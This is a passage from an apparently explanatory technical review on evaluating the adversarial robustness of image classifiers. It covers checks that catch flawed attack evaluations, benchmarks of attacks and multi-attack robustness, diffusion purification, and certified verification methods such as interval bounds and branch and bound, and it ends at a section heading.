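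Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, even though almost all had already undergone adaptive evaluation. Some developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Others had chosen a loss that didn't track misclassification, so even maximising it might not cause an error. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive evaluation can't be automated.

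### Comparing a defence with the model it was built on

Most defences add something to an existing network, so an obvious baseline is that network without the addition. Testers can run the same kind of attack on both, with the same budget.

If the undefended network also appears robust, the attack is probably broken, since ordinary networks lose nearly all their accuracy to a competent attack at the usual budgets. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the parts of a defence that are meant to provide security and attacking what remains. If the network still appears robust, some incidental change is probably interfering with the attack.

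If the attack works on the undefended network, the difference between the defended and undefended scores estimates what the defence adds. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of most of the thirteen defences to that of a baseline model, so the estimate for those defences was zero. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so we can't infer from this result what share of all published defences are useless. They also allow that some version of these techniques might improve robustness, though someone would need to show this with a strong adaptive evaluation.

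The right baseline may be a defended model. Suppose an undefended network scores 0% under attack, an adversarially trained one scores 50%, and an adversarially trained one with an extra filter scores 46%. The combination beats the undefended network by 46 points, but adding the filter lowers the score by 4 points relative to adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training needs an attack that reliably finds errors. If the added component blocks the attack, the network trains on mostly harmless perturbations and never learns to resist the harmful ones.

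Comparisons with earlier defences need up-to-date scores. If a paper reported 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced this to 80%, Carlini and colleagues say that new work should compare against 80%, because the original result was wrong.

### Comparing a randomized ensemble with one trained model

A randomized ensemble contains several networks and picks one at random for each input. The natural baseline is a single adversarially trained network, which is simpler and always produces the same output for the same input.

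Suppose an ensemble picks one network at random after the attack, choosing network i with probability pᵢ. If the attacker can fool network i on some picture, the ensemble's chance of labelling that picture correctly is at most 1 − pᵢ. If the ensemble uses two undefended networks with equal probability, and the attacker can fool each of them on every picture, its robust accuracy can't exceed 50%. It is zero if a single perturbation of each picture fools both networks. A reported score of 70% must therefore be wrong. An adversarially trained network with 50% robust accuracy would do at least as well as this ensemble.

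With ten equally likely networks, the same reasoning gives a limit of 90%, which rules out very little. The comparison then depends on how well the attack handles all ten networks at once. The usual method is to average the gradients over the random choices, but this can fail. If brightening a picture fools one of two networks and darkening it fools the other, the two gradients point in opposite directions and roughly cancel. The attack may then find neither change, leaving the measured accuracy at 100%, even though brightening every picture would reduce it to 50%. Testers can catch this error by also attacking each network separately and keeping the most damaging result for each picture.

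In the comparison by Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues described earlier, a randomized defence beat adversarial training by 13 points on CIFAR-10. Both scores are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, so the gap reflects a real advantage only if the attack on the randomized defence was about as close to the worst case as the attack on the adversarially trained network.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend testing any randomized defence by fixing the random choice and attacking the resulting deterministic classifier. If the attack still fails, randomness can't be the reason, and the attack itself is probably faulty. Once the attack succeeds, testers can gradually restore the randomness and see how much accuracy returns.

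### Comparing an attack with random noise

An optimized attack should find many more errors than random noise of the same size, as it did in the experiments by Sutton and colleagues described earlier. If noise finds as many errors as the attack, the attack probably gets no useful information from the network.

Carlini and colleagues suggest testing at least 10,000 random noise samples on each image and comparing the results with the attack's, image by image. Suppose a classifier still labels 70 of 100 images correctly under PGD, but noise within the same budget makes it mislabel five of those 70. Its accuracy under attack is then at most 65%, and a tester should assume that PGD missed other errors too, because random noise is a poor way to search for them. Even a mediocre attack can outperform noise, so doing so is little evidence that an attack is strong.

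An attack can also be compared with a longer run of itself. If doubling the number of steps uncovers more errors, the shorter run stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues say that 100 to 1,000 steps are generally enough for white-box attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255, though one defence required a million. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

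### The large-budget check

When the attack budget is large enough, simple arithmetic gives the highest score any classifier can achieve. On a scale from 0 to 1, every colour value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every test picture into the same grey square.

A deterministic classifier gives the grey square a single label k, so it is right only about pictures that belong to class k. If π_k is the share of test pictures in that class, then

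robust accuracy at budget 0.5 ≤ π_k ≤ the share of the largest class.

At a perturbation budget of about 128/255, a classifier's accuracy under the strongest attack can be at most 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. If a paper reports 40% on CIFAR-10 at this budget, its attack missed errors on at least 30% of the images, so there is little reason to trust the same attack at 8/255.

A randomized classifier that draws its label after the attack can't exceed the share of the largest class either.

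Carlini and colleagues describe the limit as random guessing, which is correct when the classes are equally common. On unbalanced data, the limit is the score of the best constant classifier. In the earlier example, 95% of camera crops contained no pedestrian, so a constant classifier would score 95%, and a score of 90% at a budget of 0.5 would not be evidence of a mistake.

The budget at which the limit applies depends on the threat model. If the attacked picture must be stored in whole numbers from 0 to 255, there is no exact midpoint, so the attacker needs a budget of 128/255. Under the ℓ2 norm, a CIFAR-10 picture is at most 0.5 × √3,072, or about 27.7, from solid grey, so the limit applies at that budget and above.

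With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the attacker can replace any picture with any other. A classifier that ever gives two different labels must then score 0%, because for every true label there is some picture that it labels differently. Only a constant classifier, which gives every picture the same label, can score higher.

An attack can pass these checks and still be poor at small budgets, where finding errors is harder. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy over the whole range of budgets and checking that it never rises as the budget grows. They also note that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 is enough to make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable to people. Accuracy well above chance at that budget is suspicious, although the grey-square argument doesn't rule it out.

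### Planting errors for the attack to find

Zimmermann and colleagues developed a test that works at the perturbation budget the defence's developers care about. They modify the defended network so that every test picture has at least one adversarial example within that budget, then check whether the original attack finds one.

For each test picture, the tester draws random perturbed versions from well inside the permitted ball and at least one from its edge. The tester keeps every layer of the network except the last and trains a new last layer to tell the inner pictures from the edge pictures. If the new layer separates them perfectly, it gives the original picture one label and the edge pictures the other, so each edge picture is an adversarial example within the permitted ball. If the new layer can't separate them perfectly, the tester skips that picture.

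The tester then runs the developers' attack on the modified network. Zimmermann and colleagues required the attack to succeed on at least 95% of pictures. They also ran a random search with about as many queries, because passing the test is weak evidence that an attack is good if random search can pass it too.

They applied the test to thirteen published defences, all of which stronger attacks have since broken. It flagged the original evaluations of eleven. Nine of these defences were already known to be broken, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two themselves:

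| Defence | Success on planted errors, original attack | Success on planted errors, improved attack | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | 4% | 100% | 60.15% | 1% or less |
| Yang and colleagues | 26% and 63% | 99% | 99% | Below 12% |

A coding error in the evaluation by Sarkar and colleagues let some of the network's internal statistics keep changing during the attack, which altered the model's behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75.

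Yang and colleagues used a detector to reject suspicious pictures, but they tested this defence with an attack that ignored the detector. The table gives two results for the defence because Zimmermann and colleagues test detectors twice. In the first test, the attack must find planted errors that the detector accepts, and in the second, it must find planted errors that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both tests.

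The two evaluations that the test missed show some of its limits. In one, the developers had set the attack to move each picture away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label. When the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The modified network is always right about the original picture, so the two labels are the same and the mistake has no effect in the test. In the other, random search found more than 75% of the planted errors, so the test was too easy.

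An attack that fails the test may still be strong enough to break a defence. Four of the improved attacks failed it too, although they had greatly reduced the accuracy of the defences they targeted. Because all thirteen defences were weak, the experiment doesn't show how often the test would flag a sound evaluation of a strong defence. A defence with an unusual last layer also needs a custom version of the test.

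### Measuring the quality of attacks

Researchers have also begun to benchmark the attacks themselves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each attack had the same limit on queries to the network.

AttackBench takes the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found for each picture and uses these to plot a best known curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. An attack's optimality is 100% if its own curve matches this one, and 0% if it finds no errors even at the budget where the best known curve reaches zero.

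The same attack can perform very differently depending on how it is programmed. The improved form of PGD used in AutoAttack had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. A developer could therefore choose a good attack, run it as instructed and still report an inflated robustness score.

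Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used the same measure to test AutoAttack on 30 adversarially trained models. AutoAttack's optimality was at least 98% on every model under the ℓ∞ norm, but fell as low as 93.7% under the ℓ2 norm. They also built their own combination of attacks, which matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 new models under ℓ∞ and on 12 of 13 under ℓ2. AutoAttack therefore seems close to the best available attacks for adversarially trained networks at the usual ℓ∞ budgets. The results are less informative about unusual defences. An optimality of 100% would also only mean that an attack was as good as the others in the pool.

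Scionis and colleagues also found that rankings depend on the perturbation budget. When they varied it, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. A defence that outperforms a baseline at the RobustBench budget can therefore do worse than that baseline at a larger one.

### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purification had several of these problems at once. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. A purifier adds noise to an incoming picture and uses the diffusion model to remove it, which is meant to remove any adversarial perturbation as well. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

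*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says the original DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. That would be within five points of 75.28%, the best score at 8/255 in Bunzel's 2026 collection of RobustBench results.

Accurate gradients are difficult to compute through the many steps of a purifier. One shortcut is to run the purifier normally but calculate the gradient as if it returned the picture unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this works fairly well for simple filters and JPEG compression, which change pictures only slightly. Diffusion purifiers change even clean pictures considerably, so the shortcut gives misleading gradients, which make the attack much weaker.

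Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, blame the high scores on inaccurate gradients and on purifying each attacked picture only once. They argue that an attack with correct gradients can make the diffusion model itself produce adversarial output. They report that the defence collapses when the evaluation accounts for randomness and repeated attempts. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, also criticise testing each picture only once, and find that averaging gradients over the purifier's random choices can make attacks ineffective.

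Testers have to submit each attacked picture several times, because a single trial cannot show whether every picture fools the system occasionally or some pictures fool it always. If every picture has a 30% chance of fooling the system on each attempt, accuracy in one trial is about 70%, but the system would classify only 17% of the pictures correctly in all of five attempts, and fewer than 3% in all of ten. If instead 30% of the pictures always fool the system and the rest never do, accuracy is 70% however many attempts are made.

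*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) applied a version of the fixed-randomness check in which the attacker knows the purifier's random choices. It concluded that purifiers mostly rely on randomness to evade attacks and are poor at removing perturbations. A real attacker might not know the random choices, so this result explains where the robustness comes from but does not prove that the defence fails under its own threat model.

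*TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion purifiers scored 0.0% on CIFAR-10 under a DiffBreak attack that makes smooth, broad changes to a picture. The attack limits how different the picture looks instead of keeping it within a norm ball, so the result can't be compared directly with DiffPure's 70.64%. Carlini and colleagues would not count the result as breaking a claim about norm-bounded attacks, but it suggests that the purifiers would be of limited use against real attackers.

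TARO's new purifier was substantially more robust in the same test. It also resisted pictures optimized to fool one of the standard purifiers, but this is weaker evidence, because an attacker who knew about the new purifier would optimize against it directly.

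## Do defended classifiers beat random guessing when the attacker can choose among attacks?

Real attackers are not limited to one norm ball, and a classifier that resists one kind of change may fail against another. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Many models did fairly well on average, but every one scored below chance against at least one of the 180 attacks.

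The table lists the nine attack types. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes to an image. The last column gives a strength that is either common in training or taken from the paper that introduced the attack.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Strongest setting | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Pixel values, with a limit on the sum of the changes | 30 | 7.8 |
| ℓ2 | Pixel values, with a limit on Euclidean length | 2.5 | 0.5 |
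| ℓ∞ | Pixel values, with a limit on the largest change | 0.1 | 0.031 (8/255) |
| StAdv | Positions of pixels, each with its own small shift | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Elastic | Positions of pixels, with the shifts blurred together | 1 | |
| ReColor | Colours, with similar changes for neighbouring pixels | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| ℓ1 JPEG | Numbers in the compressed image, with an ℓ1 limit | 20 | |
| ℓ∞ JPEG | Numbers in the compressed image, with an ℓ∞ limit | 0.2 | |
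| LPIPS | Pixel values, with a limit on how much another network's internal features change | 0.5 | 1 |

### What the defender knows in advance

Dai and colleagues describe robustness to several attacks as a game. The defender trains a model using only the attacks they know about. The model is then tested against every attack in K, the set of attacks that may occur once it is in use. The defender wins if the model's error is at most γ times the lowest error that any model of the same kind could reach, where γ is fixed at the start.

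A defender with full knowledge can train on every attack in K. Much of the earlier work assumed this, training on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together and testing on the same three. A defender with partial knowledge can train on only some of the attacks in K. One with no knowledge has prepared for none of them, as when it trains against faint changes but the attacker uses stickers. Even a difference in strength counts as a gap in knowledge, as when a defender trains up to an ℓ2 budget of 0.50 and faces an attacker with a budget of 0.51.

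Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic case for image classifiers, because nobody can list every change that leaves a picture recognizable and researchers keep inventing new attacks. None of the 16 models was trained on the full set of attacks. Most were trained against the ℓ2 norm, the ℓ∞ norm or all three norms together, two against LPIPS attacks, and one without adversarial training.

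### The competitiveness ratio

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so 30% accuracy may be poor against a weak attack and excellent against a strong one. The competitiveness ratio adjusts for this by comparing a model with the best that any model could do against the same attack:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × (the model's accuracy under the attack) / (the best possible accuracy under that attack).

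Nobody knows the best possible accuracy, so Dai and colleagues estimated it. For each attack type and strength, they trained three copies of a fairly small network, ResNet-18, against exactly that attack and averaged their accuracy. A model's average ratio is the mean of its ratios across all the attacks and the case of no attack, and its worst-case ratio is the lowest of them.

Here is an invented example with three attacks and ten classes:

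| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Average ratio | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of networks trained on that attack | 80% | 50% | 40% | | |
| Accuracy of the defended model | 60% | 30% | 1% | | |
| Ratio of the defended model | 75 | 60 | 2.5 | 45.8 | 2.5 |
| Ratio of a random guesser | 12.5 | 20 | 25 | 19.2 | 12.5 |

The defended model is far better than guessing on average and far worse against attack C.

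A random guesser is right 10% of the time whatever the attacker does to the picture. Its worst-case ratio is at least 10, because the ratio divides its accuracy by the best possible accuracy, which can't exceed 100%. The highest worst-case ratio among the 16 models was 3.30, so under at least one attack that model's accuracy was 3.3% of the best possible accuracy, and therefore at most 3.3%.

This reasoning works in only one direction. A model with a worst-case ratio of 12 would outscore a guesser that scored 10.5 on this measure. But if the model's ratio came from an attack that networks trained on it resist 50% of the time, its accuracy under that attack would be only 6%, which is below chance.

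A constant classifier also scores at least 10 and would have come first in the worst-case ranking. The benchmark's entry rules exclude it because they require nonzero gradients, and they exclude the random guesser because they require a model to always give the same output for the same input. The rules exist because the attacks rely on gradients and could overestimate the robustness of models that lack these properties. This isn't a concern for random guesses and constant answers, because their scores can be calculated directly.

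### Good averages and near-zero worst cases

These models led the two rankings:

| Ranking | Training | Clean accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, first | Three norms together, with extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Average, second | ℓ2 norm, with a million synthetic pictures | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average, third | Three norms together | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Worst case, first | LPIPS, with variation regularization | 72.47% | 3.30 |
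| Worst case, second | LPIPS | 71.58% | 3.04 |
| Worst case, third | Manifold regularization | 72.14% | 2.47 |

The top three models in the worst-case ranking were designed to handle unforeseen attacks. LPIPS training allows any change that has little effect on the internal features of a separate network, a measure that tracks human judgements of similarity better than a norm does. Variation regularization adds a penalty when the classifier gives very different scores to two attacked versions of the same picture. Manifold regularization uses random changes instead of attacks and adds a penalty if they alter which of the network's internal units are active.

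These three models also placed fourth to sixth in the average ranking, but they had the lowest clean accuracy of the 16. Dai and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between clean accuracy and worst-case robustness, but the evidence is weak because every worst-case ratio is so close to zero.

Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. Averaged over the 20 strengths, the best ratio any model achieved was 38.48 against elastic attacks and 50.35 against StAdv. Neither ratio came from any of the three models with the best overall averages.

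Dai and colleagues also trained their own networks to see what affects the scores. Training longer against LPIPS attacks raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio. Elastic attacks caused the drop, since the lowest ratio for every other attack type improved. Adding elastic attacks to the training barely changed this pattern.

In networks trained against a single norm, the worst-case ratio dropped within the first 50 passes through the data and then stayed low. Dai and colleagues explain that an untrained network is essentially guessing, so it scores about 10% even against the worst attack. Training makes it useful on ordinary pictures but also gives the attacker something to exploit.

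A million extra synthetic pictures raised the average ratio in every kind of training they tried. The effect on the worst case varied:

| Attacks used in training | Effect of extra data on the worst-case ratio |
|---|---|
| LPIPS | Little change |
| ℓ∞ | Little change |
| ℓ2 | Fell |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | Rose |

With LPIPS training, the extra images improved resistance to attacks under the three norms and to both JPEG attacks, but made the network noticeably weaker against StAdv and ReColor. The average ratio reached 69.14, which Dai and colleagues describe as better than anything on their leaderboard. However, they used weaker norm attacks in these experiments to save computation, and they say the scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard.

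The larger networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, generally had worse ratios than ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, although earlier studies had found that larger networks can be more robust to attacks under a single norm. Dai and colleagues think larger networks may overfit to the attacks used in training.

### How far the finding can be trusted

The result holds even if the divisor was estimated poorly. The ResNet-18 networks may fall well short of the best possible accuracy, and Dai and colleagues chose which version of each network to keep by its score on the test pictures, which biases the estimate upwards. These errors could change the ratios and the order of the models, but a ratio of 3.30 still means an accuracy of 3.3% or less, because the divisor cannot exceed 100%.

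For the norm attacks, Dai and colleagues used two of the four parts of AutoAttack to save time, and they ran the StAdv and ReColor attacks for only 20 steps. Stronger attacks could only lower the scores, so weak attacks can't explain the result.

The benchmark also favours the models by limiting the attacker. It measures a model's accuracy under each attack separately and then takes the worst ratio, which assumes that the attacker uses one type of attack at one strength on every picture. An attacker who can choose a different type for each picture will do at least as much damage, and one who can both bend and recolour the same picture may do more.

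A more serious concern is that the strongest attacks may leave the object unrecognizable. If an elastic attack reshaped a deer until people took it for a horse, "horse" would be a sensible answer, but the benchmark would count it as an error. Sensible classifiers could then score below one that always gives the same answer, without having any flaw that matters in practice.

Dai and colleagues intended to include only attacks that don't visibly change a picture's class. They print sample images at each attack strength but do not report testing whether people could still label them. Several attack settings far exceed those used in training. The largest ℓ2 budget is five times the usual one, and the largest ℓ∞ budget is more than three times the usual one. That ℓ∞ budget is still only half of 0.2, the level at which Carlini and colleagues say most CIFAR-10 images become unrecognizable.

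There is good evidence that networks also fail against StAdv at moderate strengths. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested StAdv on CIFAR-10 at a strength of 0.05, half the benchmark's maximum. A network trained only against ℓ2 attacks scored 2.08%. Networks also trained on StAdv scored between 54% and 65%, so the altered pictures still contained enough information to identify the object.

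The evidence for elastic attacks is weaker. In another experiment in the same paper, ordinary ℓ2 training gave 45.13% accuracy against an elastic attack of medium strength. The two versions of the attack may not be identical, but this result suggests that the near-zero elastic scores in the benchmark may come mostly from its strongest settings. If so, the worst-case ratios exaggerate how badly the models would do against elastic changes that people would barely notice.

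The benchmark covers only CIFAR-10, because running 180 attacks on large networks or large photographs takes too much computation. All 16 models are defended through training. The entry rules exclude purifiers and classifiers that add fresh noise to each input, so the finding doesn't extend to them.

### Learning about new attacks one at a time

The 2025 paper models a defender who learns about new attacks over time. A company releases a model that resists known attacks, researchers publish a new attack, and the company has to update the model quickly without losing its earlier robustness. The defender must keep the loss below one limit against attacks it has had time to prepare for, and below a looser limit during a grace period after each new attack appears.

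The update method is based on a proof that the difference between a network's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the network's class scores, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. A network whose scores barely move under either attack therefore can't do much worse against one than the other. During training, the proposed method penalizes the distance between the scores for the original picture and those for the attacked one.

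Dai and colleagues introduced four attacks in turn: ℓ2 at 0.5, StAdv at 0.05, ℓ∞ at 8/255 and ReColor at 0.06. At each update, they briefly retrained the network on all the attacks known so far, using an attack more often if it caused more errors. In the table, a picture counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under all four attacks, including those it has not yet trained on. This is the stricter test, in which the attacker chooses the type of attack for each picture.

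| Attacks known so far | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1.24% | 31.27% |
| ℓ2, StAdv | 13.80% | 15.29% |
| ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ | 28.63% | 35.52% |
| ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞, ReColor | 29.44% | 34.92% |

With the penalty, the network beat chance against this attacker after training on only one of the four attacks. Updating it to defend against StAdv then halved its score, because its accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks fell from 34.00% to 15.36%. An update that protects against one attack can make the network more vulnerable to another, and a defender who tests only known attacks would miss this.

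Training a new network on the most damaging of the four attacks for each picture gave slightly better accuracy, 37.44%, but took 61 hours, while the whole sequence of updates took 27. Training from scratch did better than updating on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 results still show that a classifier can do much better than chance when the attacker has a short list of attacks at moderate strengths.

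The paper also tested networks trained on only one norm against 12 types of attack, including artificial snow, wood-grain patterns and kaleidoscope shapes. With this many attacks, random guessing, which is right 10% of the time, was again hard to beat. The table compares ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training with a version that also penalizes changes in the scores under random noise.

| How the result is counted | Ordinary training | With the noise penalty |
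|---|---|---|
| Average over the 12 attacks | 48.66% | 51.63% |
| Most damaging single attack | 6.34% | 26.57% |
| Most damaging attack for each picture | 1.31% | 8.36% |

The network with the noise penalty scores well above the 10% expected from random guessing when each of the 12 attacks is tested separately. Its accuracy falls to 8.36% when the attacker can choose an attack for each picture, because different attacks succeed on different pictures. This was the best result among the ten networks compared. A classifier that gives every picture the same label would score 10% on this test, however many attacks the tester added.

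### Norms are only part of the problem

Some later work considers several norms but leaves out changes such as bending and recolouring. In a 2026 preprint, Talluri tested ten RobustBench models trained against the ℓ∞ norm. The abstract reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the results section describes that figure as the average drop from accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks to accuracy under the most damaging norm. In that section, average accuracy over the norms was 12.3 points below accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, so the gap between the average and the worst case was 11.2 points.

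The ten models had a mean accuracy of about 64% under AutoAttack, so a drop of 23.5 points would leave about 40%, well above chance. This doesn't contradict the 2023 benchmark. Talluri names specific attacks only for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and one of the ℓ∞ attacks is the single-step fast gradient sign method. He also defines the competitiveness ratio differently, as a model's average accuracy over the norms divided by its own best accuracy under any one of them, so his ratios can't show whether a model has improved on 3.30.

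Scionis and colleagues also use several norms, plotting accuracy against budget for ℓ0 (the number of values changed), ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. This avoids judging a model at one arbitrary budget, but a model could do well on all four curves and still be vulnerable to StAdv.

Proofs of robustness can also cover several norms. The ℓ2 size of a change is never greater than its ℓ1 size, or than √d times its ℓ∞ size in d dimensions. A proof that covers all ℓ2 changes up to 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 picture therefore also covers ℓ1 changes up to 0.5 and ℓ∞ changes up to about 2.3/255. These limits are much smaller than the usual budgets of 7.8 and 8/255, respectively, so useful guarantees for all three norms require proving more. The 2023 benchmark paper cites an earlier method by Croce and Hein for provable robustness against every ℓp norm with p of at least 1.

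If a developer proves a picture safe under each norm separately, it is safe whichever norm the attacker picks. But these proofs guarantee little when parts of the picture move. Shifting the edge between a black area and a white one by a single pixel can change the values along it from 0 to 255, which exceeds any usual ℓ∞ budget, though a person would hardly notice.

### Results on the same benchmark since 2023

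The MultiRobustBench website still ranks defences separately by average and worst-case ratio, using the same nine attack types and 20 strengths. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives average results on this benchmark for a later training method. The method starts from an adversarially trained network and trains it further on one attack type at a time. It favours attacks that have recently improved the network's overall robustness, but keeps trying the others in case they have become more useful.

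Wang and colleagues compared it with an existing defence for each of four network designs:

| Network | Average ratio, existing defence | Average ratio, new method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.74 | 61.87 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 52.17 | 51.89 |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.54 | 61.05 |
| ResNet-50 | 58.49 | 57.17 |

The new method won only one comparison, and none of its scores reached the 2023 score of 67.76. Its main advantage was that it needed less computation, using less than a tenth as much as the existing defence for the WRN-28-10 network.

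In their own tests, Wang and colleagues used 21 attacks and reported a weighted average accuracy, with half the weight on three norm-based attacks and half on the other 18. They adjusted the strengths of those 18 so that most left their starting CIFAR-10 network with 20% to 60% accuracy. The weighted average on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.51% to 51.79%. This is a large improvement, but an average can rise while accuracy against the worst attack stays near zero.

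Wang and colleagues do not give a worst-case competitiveness ratio, and no published model appears to have a worst-case ratio of 10 or more on the full benchmark. The test that produced the 37.44% accuracy against four known attacks was easier in one important respect, because the network had trained on every attack at the strength used in the test.

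## How can accuracy under attack be proved for a given network?

A successful attack on an image may exist even if every attack tried has failed. A certificate rules this out because it is a proof that the correct class keeps the highest score everywhere in the perturbation set.

The margin is the difference z_y − z_j, where z_y is the score of the correct class and z_j is the score of some other class. The prover has to show that the smallest margin, over all permitted pictures and all wrong classes, is above zero. This doesn't require the exact minimum, since a positive lower bound on it is enough. If the lower bound is negative, either the picture is vulnerable or the bound is too low.

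Certificates based on random sampling hold only with a stated confidence, and certificates against patches require separate methods. The methods for norm balls described next are designed to prove accuracy with certainty.

### Interval bounds on a small network

Interval bound propagation, which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) credits to Gowal and colleagues, tracks the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network could take. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, A and B:

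a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = max(0, a₁) and h₂ = max(0, a₂)

z_A = h₁ + 0.5 and z_B = h₂.

The function max(0, a), called a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The correct class for the input (1, 1) is A, and its scores are 2.5 for A and 0 for B. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the attacker can set each coordinate to any value from 0 to 2.

The sum a₁ then lies between 0 and 4, and the difference a₂ between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies between 0 and 4 and h₂ between 0 and 2. So z_A is at least 0.5, z_B is at most 2, and the margin is at least 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. Because this lower bound is negative, the method can't certify the input.

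Yet class A scores highest for every input in the set. The bound combines h₁ = 0, which requires x₁ = 0, with h₂ = 2, which requires x₁ = 2, and no input can meet both requirements. Interval bounds do not account for the hidden units sharing their inputs. In a deep network the error tends to build up, because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

Computing interval bounds takes little more computation than running the network normally. If the inputs to a layer have interval centres c and half-widths r, its outputs before the ReLU have centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where W holds the weights, |W| their absolute values and b the constants.

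### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps the bounds as formulas in the inputs, so shared inputs can cancel. In the example, a₁ is never negative, so h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. The other unit is unstable, meaning a₂ can be positive or negative within the perturbation set, so its ReLU can be on or off.

A straight line can bound an unstable ReLU from above. If a ranges from l to u, the line u(a − l)/(u − l) meets the ReLU at both ends and lies above it in between. For a₂, which ranges from −2 to 2, the line is a₂/2 + 1. Putting it in place of h₂ gives

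margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (½(x₁ − x₂) + 1) + 0.5 = ½x₁ + 1½x₂ − 0.5.

The right-hand side has a minimum of −0.5, when both inputs are 0. This bound is 1 higher than the interval bound but is still not a proof. The remaining slack comes mostly from inputs near a₂ = 0, where the line is at 1 and the ReLU is at 0.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why a positive result would be trustworthy. The relaxed region contains every point on the real ReLU, so the relaxed outputs include every real output. If the margin is positive for every relaxed output, it is also positive for every real one.

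If h₂ had raised the margin instead of lowering it, the prover would have needed a line below the ReLU. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 works. The α-CROWN method adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as possible. Every slope in that range gives a valid bound, so the result is still correct if the search finds poor slopes, though it may be weaker.

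### Splitting into cases

The prover can remove the slack by treating the two states of the unstable unit separately. If a₂ is at most 0, then h₂ = 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5. If a₂ is at least 0, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 2x₂ + 0.5. Both margins are at least 0.5 when x₁ and x₂ are between 0 and 2, so the input is certified.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at budget 1 | Proves class A for budgets below |
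|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Linear relaxation | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Splitting into cases | 0.5 | 1.25 |

With a budget of 1.25, an attacker can reach (1, −0.25), where the two classes tie, so no method could prove a stronger guarantee than the one in the last row.

Splitting of this kind is called branch and bound. The program computes a bound for each case, counts the case as proved if the bound is positive, and splits it again otherwise. It stops when every case is proved or when it finds a real counterexample. A verifier that would always reach one of these two outcomes, given unlimited time, is called complete. With n unstable units there can be 2ⁿ cases, which is over a billion for 30 units, so the method is practical only if most of them can be proved after a few splits.

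Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the winning program, α,β-CROWN, works. It uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds, optimises the slopes as α-CROWN does and then splits unstable units into cases. The β in its name stands for multipliers that add the conditions of each case, such as a₂ ≥ 0, to the calculation of the bounds. The bounds are then tighter because they only have to hold for inputs that satisfy those conditions. The program also adds cutting planes, which are constraints that rule out impossible combinations in the relaxed problem. For smaller networks, it can pass the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, a general tool for optimisation with on-off choices.

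### What complete verification costs

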